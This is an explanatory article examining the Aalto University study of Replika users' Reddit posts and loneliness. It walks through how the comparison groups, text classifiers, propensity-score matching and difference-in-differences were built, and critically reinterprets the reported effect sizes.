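# The Aalto University study of AI companions and loneliness

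## What the study is and the question it addresses

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, emotional support or romance. In April 2026, a team led from Aalto University in Finland reported that people who posted on Reddit about one such chatbot, Replika, showed more signs of loneliness in their writing than comparable Reddit users did. The team also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, some of whom described withdrawing from other people. The main question is whether companions make people lonely or lonely people turn to companions, and it could well be both.

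*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined a statistical analysis of Reddit posts with interviews. Nobody in the study received a clinical assessment. Yunhao Yuan, a doctoral researcher, and Talayeh Aledavood, a lecturer, are at Aalto. Jiaxun Zhang and Koustuv Saha are at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where Yuan did most of the work as a visiting researcher, and Renwen Zhang is at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The five researchers come from human–computer interaction, computational social science and communication, and had worked on mental health before.

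The researchers posted a preprint (a version released before peer review) in September 2025 and revised it in February 2026. Aalto University's press announcement, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, is dated 7 April on the copy from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT), which helped to fund the work. The peer-reviewed version, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026), came out on 13 April in the proceedings of CHI, the leading conference on human–computer interaction, which opened in Barcelona the same day.

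Accounts of the study differ depending on which version the writer read. The September preprint has 15 interviews and two comparison groups. One group had posted in forums about the voice assistants Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant, and the other had no posts about AI. The revision has 18 interviews and adds a third comparison group of people who posted in forums about general chatbots.

The extra group, users of general chatbots, matters more than the extra interviews. Asking Alexa for the weather is not much like confiding in Replika, so a difference between Alexa and Replika users might come from long conversations with any chatbot, or from being the sort of person who has them. Users of general chatbots are a closer match. The main result still held with this group included. Loneliness language, meaning the share of a person's posts and comments that a text classifier labels as lonely,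 was higher among Replika users than in any of the three comparison groups. Other reported results changed slightly. The preprint's abstract listed more readable writing among the changes after people took up Replika. The published abstract drops readability and adds depression to the kinds of distress that rose.

### Replika and other AI companions

Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, lost her best friend in a car accident in 2015 and began coding a chatbot meant to replace him. Her company, Luka, launched Replika in 2017, before the large language models that now power such products were available. Kuyda told Rödder (2026), in *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, that users could think of Replika as "a therapist, friend and partner all in one". She stepped down as chief executive in early 2025, and Dmytro Klochko took over.

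Users of the app create a character and pick a type of relationship with it. Some types, such as partner or spouse, cost money, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* (May 2025). Users can also write a backstory that serves as the character's memories. The chatbot recalls earlier conversations and sends messages unprompted. Claire Boine, a law researcher who signed up to see what it was like, told the magazine that within two minutes of downloading the app she received the message "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?"

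In early 2023, the company behind Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, which caused widespread distress among users, as Yuan and colleagues note. Their data cover this period. The company fully rebuilt the app in 2026 as Replika 2.0, with video calls, 3D avatars and a new memory system. The people in the Aalto study used earlier versions.

It is hard to say how many people use Replika. The company's website lists more than 42 million users. That seems to include everyone who ever signed up, since Klochko (2026), in *AI isn't the problem, it just forgot real life*, gives a slightly earlier figure of 40 million alongside the two million people who joined in the first two months. Kahn (2023), in *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*, reported that the company claimed 2 million active users and 500,000 paying subscribers in July 2023. Yuan and colleagues put the total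 at about 30 million by 2024, so perhaps one user in fifteen was active, though the dates don't quite match. The Aalto analysis covers 1,984 people who wrote about Replika on Reddit, a small and probably unusual subset even of the active users.

Rödder counted more than 300 active companion apps. One of Replika's competitors is Character.AI, where users talk to fictional characters, public figures or personas they create themselves. Many people also find companionship in chatbots that weren't designed for it. General assistants such as ChatGPT are mainly tools for answering questions, drafting text and giving practical guidance. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection.

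Counting people gives a very different impression from counting messages. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) describes a survey in which 27% of American adults who use the internet had social or emotional interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. A third of those people, or about 9% of adult internet users, considered the chatbot a friend. Somebody who asks ChatGPT for forty recipes and confides in it once adds very little to the share of personal messages, yet may still count as a companion user. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), which ran the survey with the university's polling team, applies that label to people who have used these systems for social, emotional and personal purposes.

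The share is higher still among young people. The polling company Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% said they had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

Some of the general-chatbot users in the Aalto study's comparison group were probably confiding in ChatGPT, which makes them AI companion users too. If companions do affect loneliness, including these people would shrink the measured difference between the groups.

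### Loneliness and isolation

Yuan and colleagues define loneliness as distress at the perceived absence of meaningful relationships. This differs from physical isolation, since a person can live alone without feeling lonely or feel lonely while living with others. The first 15 interviewees completed a standard questionnaire, the three-item UCLA Loneliness Scale. They rated from 1 (hardly ever) to 3 (often) how often they lacked companionship, felt left out and felt isolated from others. Although six of the 15 were married or had a partner, the group's average on every question was a little above 2 ("some of the time").

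The distinction between isolation and loneliness matters because the usual worry about AI companions combines the claim that spending time with a chatbot and confiding in it replace contact with people (the displacement hypothesis) with the claim that users end up lonelier. Either could be true without the other. Someone who lets friendships lapse and is content with Replika has become more isolated but not lonelier. One interviewee came close to this, saying that Replika was "enough for me". Someone else might keep every friend and still feel lonelier because the chatbot's replies remind them of what is missing.

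Public statements about the study do not consistently separate social contact from loneliness. "Over time, people stop reaching out," Aledavood said in Aalto's announcement, which is a claim about contact. The Reddit analysis measured loneliness by the distress people expressed, not by how often they saw friends. Klochko also makes a claim about contact, but he takes the opposite view, that Replika deepens human connection and makes people more social.

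### Why a link between use and loneliness is hard to interpret

Lonely people have more reason than others to download an AI companion. Yuan and colleagues paraphrase a post from a Replika forum whose writer had been losing friends, was living on a fixed income, and wanted to know whether Replika could help and was worth the money. A classifier might well label that post as lonely, correctly, but the writer was still deciding whether to use the app. Many of the interviewees had turned to AI companions during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship, according to Aalto University. But when researchers at the MIT Media Lab surveyed 404 regular users of AI companions, only 12% said that coping with loneliness had drawn them to the apps, Scientific American reported. Still, a modestly higher share of lonely people among new users is enough to make users look lonelier than non-users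 on the day they sign up.

A simple comparison of users with everyone else can therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new users average 7 on the three-question UCLA scale, where totals run from 3 to 9, that other people average 5, and that the app lowers its users' average to 6.5. A survey taken then would find users 1.5 points lonelier than other people, and a careless reader would conclude that the app does harm. Kuyda makes a version of this argument in the app's defence, telling Rödder that the loneliness epidemic predates companion apps. That may be right about the epidemic's origin, but it doesn't show whether the apps now make it better or worse.

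Gallup's researchers had the same difficulty. The young people in their survey who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but according to Gault, the researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness had led people to AI, whether AI had affected their social lives, or whether other circumstances explained the link.

The "other circumstances" are a problem even for studies that follow people over time. If a man's marriage ends in February and he installs Replika in March, his posts may be sadder for the rest of the year than they were the year before. A before-and-after comparison would show loneliness language rising around the time he took up the app, even if the app had no effect. The Aalto team tried to deal with this by comparing changes among Replika users with changes among other Reddit users who had looked similar beforehand. But they concede that they cannot rule out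 unmeasured causes such as concurrent life events, and that an observational study like theirs cannot establish "true causality".

Loneliness may also lead a person to use the app while heavy use makes the same person lonelier. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to look for both effects. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a research summary on an app maker's website, reports that Folk and Dunn found that more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness and that lonelier people turned to chatbots more.

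### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have approached the question in several ways. Text traces such as Reddit posts can show how thousands of people's writing changed over a long period without relying on anyone's memory, but public writing is only a proxy for how people feel. Interviews can show how a person came to depend on a companion and what that person thinks it did to them, but 18 interviews cannot establish how common the experience is. With surveys, researchers can ask about loneliness directly and reach people who never post online. Surveying the same people repeatedly can also show whether the loneliness or the companion use came first.

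Randomised experiments assign people by chance to use a chatbot or go without, so the reasons that normally lead someone to an AI companion cannot explain the result. They provide the best evidence on cause, but they tend to be short, and their results depend heavily on what the researchers ask people to do. De Freitas and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that AI companions relieve loneliness about as well as talking to another person does. Zhao and colleagues asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, and those who stopped for fourteen days ended up slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day. The two findings may differ because most people in the second experiment used AI mainly for productivity, and some of them asked other people for help once they had to do without it.

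## How the Reddit comparison was built

Yuan and colleagues did not control who used Replika, so they analyzed posts already on Reddit. This kind of study is called a quasi-experiment. It has the groups and before-and-after measurements of an experiment, but people sorted themselves into the groups.

### Selecting the Replika users

Reddit is a collection of forums, each with its own topic and a name that starts with "r/". The largest one about Replika, r/replika, had more than 82,000 members in December 2025. The team gathered every available post made there between 1 January 2023 and 1 February 2025, a total of 47,923 posts by 10,643 people.

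People can post in a forum about an app without using it. To identify users, the researchers extracted the 100 most common phrases of two to four words and checked by hand which ones implied that the writer had a Replika. All of those contained "my Replika" or "my Rep". The 3,451 people who had written either phrase, about a third of the total, became the pool of Replika users.

This rule probably lets in few non-users, since people who have never used the app rarely write "my Replika". But it must miss a fair number of real users. For example, one post that the researchers paraphrase describes a companion named Angel as an assistant and close friend, and the rule would miss someone who only ever wrote about "Angel".

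The final analysis covers 1,984 of the 3,451 people, less than a fifth of everyone who posted in r/replika over those 25 months. The researchers removed the other 1,467 during matching, mostly because they couldn't find similar people to compare them with.

### The start date and the two years

Reddit does not record when people installed Replika, so the researchers used the day a person first posted or commented in any of seven Replika forums as the start date. This date can be too early, as when someone asks the forum whether the app is worth the money before using it, or too late, as when someone talks to Replika for a year before looking for other users online.

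A user's start date and the phrase that qualifies them for the study can also come from different posts. Suppose a woman asks in March whether the app is any good and writes about "my Replika" in June. Her start date is in March, but she is included because of the June post. If she had given up in April without writing either phrase, she would not be in the study.

The team collected everything each person had posted publicly on Reddit, in any forum, from one year before their start date to one year after. A start date in March 2023, for example, gives a window from March 2022 to March 2024. Because these windows cover different calendar periods, the researchers lined people up by counting days from the start date, so day −30 is thirty days before it for everyone.

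Nobody enrolled in the Reddit part of the study, and the team collected the posts after people had written them. Aalto University described the research as covering "a two-year period", which readers could easily mistake for scientists following Replika users for two years. Only the second year comes after the start date. The team also can't tell from the posts how long anyone kept using Replika, so someone who deleted the app after two weeks counts the same as someone who talked to it every night.

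The second year also cannot have been complete for everyone who first posted late in the collection period. The team released its first results in September 2025. Someone who first posted in a Replika forum in December 2024 had at most nine months of later posts by then, so the study must have either used a shortened second year for that person or left them out.

### The comparison groups

If Replika users sounded lonelier in the second year, the cause could be something that affected everyone on Reddit, such as a run of bad news. So the researchers also tracked posts by three groups of other people over the same period.

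| Group | Where the researchers found them | People after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Replika users | r/replika | 1,984 |
| General chatbots | Forums on ChatGPT, Claude and Google Gemini | 5,849 |
| Voice assistants | Forums on Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant | 5,657 |
| No AI posts | r/aww (cute animals) and r/movies | 6,770 |

The group with no AI posts shows how Reddit users' writing changed in general. If Replika users differ from that group, the reason might be that they like new technology or often discuss it. Comparing them with the voice-assistant group makes that explanation less likely, and comparing them with the general-chatbot group, the closest match, makes it even less likely.

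People who never posted about AI have no first AI post to use as a start date, so the researchers gave each of them a placebo date. They spread these dates over the calendar in the same pattern as the Replika users' real start dates. They checked the match with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. The gap was 0.006, so on any given day the share of Replika users who had reached their start date was within 0.6 percentage points of the share of the other group who had reached their placebo date. A bleak winter or a stock market crash should therefore fall into the "after" year about equally often in both groups.

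Before matching, the group with no AI posts contained 10,055 people who had written 21,368,841 posts and comments over their two years. That is an average of nearly three a day each, although a few very prolific people probably raise it. The study compares two groups of people who write a lot online.

### Turning posts into outcomes

The researchers scored each person's writing on twenty measures, grouped into affective (emotional), behavioural and cognitive outcomes. With that many measures, some differences will look significant by chance, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard for each test as the number of tests rises.

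To measure loneliness language, one of the affective outcomes, the team trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. It learns which single words and runs of two or three words tend to separate lonely posts from others. If someone wrote 500 posts and comments in a year and the classifier labelled 15 of them as lonely, that person's loneliness language for the year would be 3%.

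The labelled examples came from *Many Ways to Be Lonely* (2022), for which Jiang, Jiang and colleagues collected posts from 2018 to 2020 in two forums about loneliness, r/lonely and r/loneliness, and two for young people, r/youngadults and r/college. Trained research assistants judged the posts that looked lonely, three to each post, and a post stayed in the set if at least two agreed that the writer was disclosing loneliness. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues took posts from the two young people's forums that contained no words such as "alone" or "left out", and paid online workers to confirm that the writers did not sound lonely. They ended up with roughly 3,000 posts of each kind.

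The loneliness measure is therefore based on the judgments of human readers who were looking specifically for loneliness. However, the examples were narrower than the text the Aalto team later classified. Every example had at least 25 words, but the team applied the classifier to comments as well as posts, and many Reddit comments are a single line. All the non-lonely examples came from students and young adults, so the classifier may have partly learned to distinguish r/lonely from college talk, as well as lonely from not lonely.

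The classifier correctly labeled about 90% of the test posts, which the researchers had kept out of its training. That is good for a program that only looks at short runs of words, but the test posts resembled the training set, so the figure doesn't measure its accuracy on ordinary Reddit posts.

Four more classifiers cover depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal thinking. They come from earlier work by Koustuv Saha, one of the Aalto study's five researchers, and *Psychosocial Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Saha, Torous and colleagues, 2020) describes how they work. Their example posts were labelled by the forum they appeared in, not by people reading them. Posts in r/depression were used as examples of depression, and posts in r/SuicideWatch as examples of suicidal thinking. The comparison set was 20 million posts from 20 general forums, including r/aww and r/movies, the two forums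 that later supplied the Aalto study's group with no AI posts. These classifiers also reached about 90% accuracy on test posts.

Other researchers had checked these four classifiers against human judgement. Saha and colleagues report that experts who rated Twitter posts by the criteria of the American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5, agreed with the classifiers 87% of the time. In another check, human coders noticed that the classifiers flagged not only first-hand distress but also messages of support and requests for help, such as "Are there any resources I can use to talk to someone about depression?" A rise in depression language can therefore include people asking for help or offering it.

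The remaining affective measures rely on word lists. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a standard dictionary program, counts how often a person uses words from psychologically meaningful categories. The team used the frequency of emotional words as one outcome. Five of the cognitive outcomes also come from LIWC, including words about thinking and perceiving, words about time, and a category called interpersonal focus.

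To measure grief, Yuan and colleagues used a list of 2,357 words and phrases typical of grief forums, which earlier researchers had compiled using more than 50,000 posts. They found these terms in each person's writing and looked up two published ratings for them, valence (how pleasant a word is) and activation (how intense or aroused it is). They then averaged each rating, giving more weight to a person's more distinctive terms. The averages don't measure how often someone writes about grief. If a widower's grief valence goes up, the grief-related words he uses have become more pleasant on average, but he may be writing about his wife more or less than before.

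The behavioural outcomes describe activity on Reddit:

- posting frequency, the average number of posts and comments a day
- active days, the number of days with at least one post or comment
- interactivity, the number of replies to other people's posts divided by the number of posts the person started
- topical diversity, the distance between a person's posts and the average post in the group

To measure topical diversity, the researchers used a language model trained on news to turn each post into a list of 300 numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how far each list pointed away from the group's average. Someone who writes only about beekeeping could score high, because beekeeping is far from what the others discuss. The measure therefore doesn't quite match its name, which suggests variety within one person's posts.

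Three simple text statistics complete the cognitive outcomes. Complexity is the average number of words per sentence, and repeatability is the share of words that a person repeats. Readability is the Coleman–Liau index:

$$0.0588\,L - 0.296\,S - 15.8$$

$L$ is the number of letters per 100 words and $S$ is the number of sentences per 100 words. Text with 450 letters and 6 sentences per 100 words scores about 8.9. Longer words and sentences raise the score, so a higher "readability" score means the text is harder to read.

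### Matching

The researchers would have liked to know what each Replika user would have written without Replika, but nobody can observe that. The next best option is to look at what similar people wrote, which requires deciding what counts as similar.

The team described each person by four sets of traits from before the start date. The first set covers activity on Reddit, such as the number of posts and active days. The second is how often the person used each of the 500 most common words, which gives a rough picture of their interests and circumstances. The third is the LIWC categories, and the fourth is the person's earlier levels of loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal language, together with the grief scores. Including these earlier levels means that the study compares Replika users with people whose posts sounded about as lonely as theirs did in the year before.

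No two people agree on more than 500 traits, so the researchers compressed them into one number, the propensity score. This is the estimated probability that a person with those traits belongs to the Replika group. They calculated it by logistic regression, which gives each trait a weight, adds up the weighted traits to get a total $z$, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{propensity score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

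A person whose earlier posts look like those of a future Replika user gets a high score, whether or not they joined a Replika forum. Two people with the same score may still differ considerably, since one person's score may come from sad posts and the other's from frequent posting. Across a group with similar scores, though, these differences should roughly cancel out.

The researchers then divided the scale from 0 to 1 into 100 equal strata, so that scores between 0.20 and 0.21, for example, fell into the same one. They dropped people whose scores were more than two standard deviations from the average. They also dropped any stratum without at least five Replika users and five people from the corresponding comparison group, because comparisons between such small groups are unreliable. Seventy strata remained, with an average of 28 Replika users in each. *Understanding Side Effects of Antidepressants*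 had used a similar method to study Twitter users who said they took these drugs, also with 100 strata but with 2,000 words instead of 500.

These rules explain most of the fall from 3,451 Replika users to 1,984. They exclude users with too few counterparts, who may well include some of the most distinctive Replika users, those whose earlier writing resembled that of hardly anyone in the other groups. The resulting comparison is fairer, but it applies only to Replika users who already looked reasonably like other Reddit users.

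To check the match, the researchers calculated a standardised difference for every trait, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between people. The largest was 0.42 before matching and 0.23 after it. By the convention the team followed, groups are comparable if every trait is below 0.25, so the match passed, though narrowly on its worst trait. For comparison, men's heights typically vary by about 7 centimetres around the average, so a standardised difference of 0.42 in height would be 2.9 centimetres and one of 0.23 would be 1.6.

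The researchers' first estimate was what they call the average treatment effect. Within each of the 70 strata, they subtracted the comparison users' average outcome from the Replika users' average. They then averaged these differences, weighting each by the number of Replika users in the stratum. Because of this weighting, the estimate describes the kind of person who took up Replika, not Reddit users in general.

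### Difference-in-differences

Matching can only account for traits that the researchers measured. Replika users might, for example, be more candid than other people in a way that word counts don't detect, and so always admit to more loneliness in public. The second estimate, difference-in-differences, accounts for lasting differences like this by comparing changes instead of levels.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that loneliness language developed as follows:

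| Invented figures | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika users | 4.0% | 4.6% | +0.6 points |
| Comparison group | 3.0% | 3.2% | +0.2 points |
| Gap between the groups | 1.0 point | 1.4 points | +0.4 points |

Replika users were 1.4 points lonelier than non-users in the second year, but 1.0 of those points was there before they started using the app. Replika users' loneliness rose by 0.6 points, while non-users' rose by 0.2. The difference-in-differences is 0.6 minus 0.2, or 0.4 points. If Replika users are more candid, that raises both their before and after figures, so the subtraction removes it.

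The researchers made this calculation by regression, using daily figures for each person and running it separately against each comparison group. They left out active days, which have no sensible daily value. Their equation, in the shorthand of statistical software, is:

$$y_{a,d} \sim a_t * \delta(d \ge 0) + d + s_a$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $y_{a,d}$ is the outcome, such as loneliness language, for person $a$ on day $d$.
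- $d$ is the day counted from the start date or placebo date. As a separate term, it allows for a steady drift over time that both groups share.
- $a_t$ is 1 for a Replika user and 0 for a member of the comparison group.
- $\delta(d \ge 0)$ is 0 before the start date and 1 from that day on.
- $s_a$ is the person's stratum from the matching, so that the regression takes account of how Replika-like people were beforehand.

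The sign $\sim$ means "depends on". The asterisk stands for more than multiplication, because it tells the software to include $a_t$ and $\delta$ separately as well as their product. Written out, with a number to estimate in front of each term, the central part is:

$$\beta_0 + \beta_1 a_t + \beta_2\,\delta + \beta_3\,(a_t \times \delta)$$

In the invented example, ignoring the drift and the strata, $\beta_0$ is 3.0, the comparison group's level in the first year. $\beta_1$ is 1.0, the initial gap between the groups, and $\beta_2$ is 0.2, the change shared by both groups. These add up to 4.2, but the Replika users' second-year figure is 4.6. The product $a_t \times \delta$ equals 1 only for Replika users after their start date, so $\beta_3$ is the remaining 0.4, the difference-in-differences. A positive $\beta_3$ for loneliness language means that it rose more, or fell less, among Replika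 users than in the comparison group.

Reading $\beta_3$ as the effect of Replika requires the parallel trends assumption: without the app, both groups' loneliness language would have changed by the same amount, and the gap in the invented example would have stayed at 1.0 point. If future Replika users' loneliness language was going to rise by 0.4 points more than other people's anyway, the method would estimate an effect of 0.4 points even if the app did nothing.

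No data can confirm what would have happened without the app, but the year before the start date allows a partial check. If the groups' outcomes were already diverging that year, the assumption would be doubtful. The researchers plotted smoothed curves of the outcomes on a logarithmic scale, inspected them by eye, and saw no systematic divergence before the start date. This inspection would catch a large difference in trend but could miss a slight one. It also cannot detect a change that coincided with the start date, such as the end of a marriage.

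## What the Reddit data showed

In the year after their start date, Replika users used more language about loneliness than any of the three comparison groups, and more about suicide. The table shows both results as Yuan and colleagues report them. "Difference" is the matched comparison (the average treatment effect, as a percentage) and "DiD" is the difference-in-differences.

| Comparison group | Loneliness: difference | Loneliness: DiD | Suicidal thinking: difference | Suicidal thinking: DiD |
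|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots | +91% | +0.58 | +52% | +1.39 |
| Voice assistants | +106% | +0.58 | +28% | +0.95 |
| No AI posts | +63% | +0.44 | +38% | +0.61 |

The same outcome can be 106% higher by one method and 0.58 higher by the other because the two columns are in different units, although the paper puts a percent sign on both.

The DiD figures are probably regression coefficients multiplied by 100. The September preprint gives a figure of 149.28 for readability compared with voice-assistant users. It is implausible that people's writing became 149% harder to read in a year, but a rise of 1.49 points on the readability index is possible. Loneliness language is measured as a share of posts, so 0.58 would then mean 0.58 percentage points, or about one post in 170. For someone who writes 500 posts and comments a year, that is about three more containing loneliness language than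 the comparison group's trend would predict.

The 106% is a relative increase, so the absolute change depends on how common lonely posts were to begin with. A rise from 6 to 12 lonely posts per thousand is a 100% increase, and so is a rise from 300 to 600. Lonely posts seem to be rare in these data, so the same result can be described as a doubling or as a change of half a percentage point.

### How large the differences are

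Even a doubling can be small compared with the ordinary variation between people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group averages 6 lonely posts per thousand and another averages 12, but individuals typically differ from their group's average by 30 because most people write almost none and a few write many. The effect size, Cohen's d, works like the standardised differences used to check the matching. Here it is the difference between the averages, 6, divided by 30, which gives 0.2, conventionally a small effect.

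In the September preprint, Cohen's d for loneliness language is 0.19 compared with voice-assistant users and 0.14 compared with people with no AI posts. The February revision omits the Cohen's d column, so it gives the 106% figure without the effect sizes that put it in proportion.

If you picked one Replika user and one voice-assistant user at random, the Replika user would have the higher share of lonely posts about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. This is a rough estimate because it assumes bell-shaped distributions, which loneliness language surely doesn't have. The effect of 0.19 is also smaller than the largest imbalance that remained between the groups after matching, 0.23, though that imbalance may have been on a trait that has little to do with loneliness.

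The result is still statistically significant after the correction for testing twenty outcomes. With thousands of people in each group, a study can detect very small differences, and significance only means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

In the September preprint, Yuan and colleagues wrote that suicidal thinking and loneliness showed "the most pronounced and concerning effects". These may be the most concerning effects, but loneliness is the most pronounced only in percentages. By Cohen's d, it ranks joint ninth of the twenty outcomes with either comparison group. The largest effects relative to voice-assistant users are for the two grief scores (0.45 and 0.42), followed by words about time (0.32) and interpersonal focus (0.29). Suicidal thinking has a d of 0.12 relative to voice-assistant users and 0.19 relative to people with no AI posts.

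A small average effect can still matter, because it could come from a few dozen Replika users becoming much more distressed while most users' writing stayed the same. It isn't possible to tell from the published averages whether this happened or everyone shifted slightly.

### The decline in the comparison groups

The paper's table of results also has a column headed "mean difference", with a separate figure for each group. It appears to show how much the group changed between the first year and the second. For loneliness language the figures are:

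| Group | Mean difference |
|---|---|
| Replika users | +0.03 |
| General chatbots | −0.43 |
| Voice assistants | −0.47 |
| No AI posts | −0.30 |

Loneliness language hardly changed among Replika users but fell in all three comparison groups. That fall accounts for more than nine-tenths of the gap in each comparison. These figures suggest that the other groups became less lonely, but someone who reads that loneliness language was 106% higher will probably think Replika users became lonelier.

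The paper does not define the column's unit, so this reading needs some care. The figures make most sense as proportions of the first year's level, with +0.03 meaning a rise of 3% and −0.47 a fall of 47%. Other rows of the table offer a way to check. For interpersonal focus, the September preprint has +0.10 for Replika users and −0.03 for voice-assistant users. If these are proportions, Replika users finished at 1.10 times their starting level and voice-assistant users at 0.97 times theirs:

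$$\frac{1 + 0.10}{1 - 0.03} = 1.134$$

That would put Replika users 13.4% ahead, close to the reported 13.47%. The same calculation for words about time gives 10.2%, and the reported difference is 10.20%. The loneliness results match less closely. The calculation gives 94% against voice-assistant users, compared with a reported 106%, and 47% against people with no AI posts, compared with a reported 63%. The researchers averaged their differences over 70 strata, so a calculation from the overall figures shouldn't match exactly.

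If this is right, it is possible to estimate how common lonely posts were, which the table does not show directly. Suppose that Replika users and voice-assistant users both began with a share $s$ of lonely posts. One group's share then rose by $0.03s$ and the other's fell by $0.47s$, so the difference in changes is $0.50s$. Setting this equal to the reported 0.58 percentage points gives an $s$ of about 1.2%. The other two comparisons each give about 1.3%. Starting everyone at 1.25%, the estimates per thousand posts and comments are:

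| Estimated lonely posts per 1,000 | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Replika users | 12.5 | 12.9 |
| General chatbots | 12.5 | 7.1 |
| Voice assistants | 12.5 | 6.6 |
| No AI posts | 12.5 | 8.8 |

These reconstructions could be some way off, but the three comparisons give similar starting levels. The pattern doesn't depend on the reconstructions, because +0.03 is tiny beside −0.47 whatever the unit.

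Replika could have harmed its users even though their loneliness language stayed flat. If that language would have halved without the app, as it did among voice-assistant users, then the app kept them lonelier than they would have been. Whether it did depends on the parallel trends assumption, and therefore on why loneliness language declined in the comparison groups.

Aalto University stated that use of an AI companion "coincided with increased signs of distress" in users' online language. For loneliness, the increase is about 3% on the most likely reading of the column. The description fits the results for suicidal thinking better. In the September preprint, the change in suicidal thinking was +0.12 for Replika users, −0.10 for voice-assistant users and −0.17 for people with no AI posts, so roughly half of the gap between Replika users and the other groups comes from a rise among the Replika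 users themselves. Yuan was more careful in the announcement, saying that their posts contained more of these signals "than the comparison groups".

### Results that change with the comparison

The other outcomes are harder to summarise. The next table gives the September preprint's figures for eight of them, with "ns" for results that were not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Voice assistants: difference | Voice assistants: DiD | No AI posts: difference | No AI posts: DiD |
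|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −4.8% (ns) | +1.83 | +15.0% | +1.67 |
| Anxiety | −20.3% | +0.28 (ns) | +9.6% (ns) | +0.54 |
| Stress | −1.3% (ns) | +1.35 | +9.6% | +2.12 |
| Grief valence | +15.8% | +7.58 | +6.5% | −2.54 (ns) |
| Grief activation | +17.7% | +6.02 | +7.7% | −2.91 (ns) |
| Interpersonal focus | +13.5% | +0.74 | +12.9% | +0.76 |
| Interactivity | −18.3% | −0.58 | +8.7% | +0.09 (ns) |
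| Posting frequency | +33.0% | +49.66 | −3.0% (ns) | −12.79 |

Of the twenty outcomes in that version, only loneliness, suicidal thinking and interpersonal focus are significant and point the same way in both comparisons and by both methods. This consistency is a better reason to take the loneliness result seriously than the size of its percentage.

Yuan's remark that users' posts "increasingly revolved around their relationships" is based on their scores for interpersonal focus, which the researchers count as a benefit. The scores come from a word-counting program, though, and some of those relationships may have been with Replika.

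The anxiety results were mixed, so quoting only one of them could mislead. Replika users' posts contained a fifth less anxiety language than those of voice-assistant users, a statistically significant difference. When Replika users were compared with people who had no AI posts, the matched comparison found no significant difference, but the difference-in-differences analysis found that anxiety language had risen slightly more among Replika users.

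The depression result depends on the method. The matched comparison shows slightly less depression language among Replika users than among voice-assistant users, although the difference could easily be chance, while the difference-in-differences regression shows a significant increase. That increase is puzzling because the mean-difference column shows depression language rising by 0.08 among Replika users and 0.18 among voice-assistant users, which should produce a negative estimate, not +1.83. The stress results have the same discrepancy. One possible explanation is that the regression used daily figures, which may give more weight to people who post on many days, whereas the matched comparison counted each person once. The preprint does not reconcile the two results. The published abstract lists depression language as having increased, and that claim depends more on the regression than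 the loneliness claim does.

The comparison with general chatbots is inconclusive. The revision reports the difference in depression language as 3.05% in its text and 6.36% in its table. One of these figures must be wrong, but the discrepancy matters little because both are far below the 91% for loneliness. The September preprint has a similar error: its text reports no significant change in posting frequency relative to people with no AI posts, while its table marks the change (−12.79) as significant. There is no sign that such errors affect the loneliness figures, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact values.

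Replika users had higher scores on both grief measures than either comparison group, but the difference-in-differences estimate supports this only against voice-assistant users. Against people with no AI posts, the estimate is negative and not significant. The phrase "greater grief expression" in the published abstract is easy to misread, because the scores rate how pleasant and how intense the grief-related words were, not how often people used them.

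The choice of comparison group also affects the result for posting frequency. Replika users posted a good deal more in the second year than in the first (a mean difference of +0.79), but people with no AI posts had a slightly larger increase (+0.83). Voice-assistant users increased by only 0.25. Taking up Replika was associated with about half a post more per day when compared with voice-assistant users, and about an eighth of a post less when compared with people with no AI posts.

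The remaining outcomes are mostly measures of style. Replika users used about 8% more words about thinking and perceiving than either comparison group, and 9% to 10% more words about time. Their readability scores were 4.6% higher than those of voice-assistant users, which means their text was harder to read because it had longer words or sentences. Yuan and colleagues counted this as a benefit and suggested in the September preprint that it might indicate "cognitive enhancement or emotional recovery", but it is weak evidence of recovery.

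### What the posts could not measure

None of the twenty outcomes measures offline friendship. The researchers did not know how many friends the Reddit users had, how often they saw them, or whether they spent less time with other people after they started using Replika. The researchers therefore could not use the data to test directly whether chatbots displace human contact.

Interactivity, the ratio of replies to posts started, was 18% lower among Replika users than among voice-assistant users, which the researchers suggested might reflect more introspective engagement. Yet Replika users' interactivity apparently rose slightly, by 0.07 in the mean-difference column, compared with a rise of 0.33 for voice-assistant users and a fall of 0.05 for people with no AI posts.

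The September preprint also interpreted a narrower range of topics as a sign of "reduced outreach toward human ties". The difference in topical diversity was 0.44% when compared with voice-assistant users. When compared with people who had no AI posts, the matched comparison showed no significant difference, and the difference-in-differences estimate pointed towards more diversity. Even a large drop would be weak evidence of reduced outreach, because a person can write about a single hobby with many friends.

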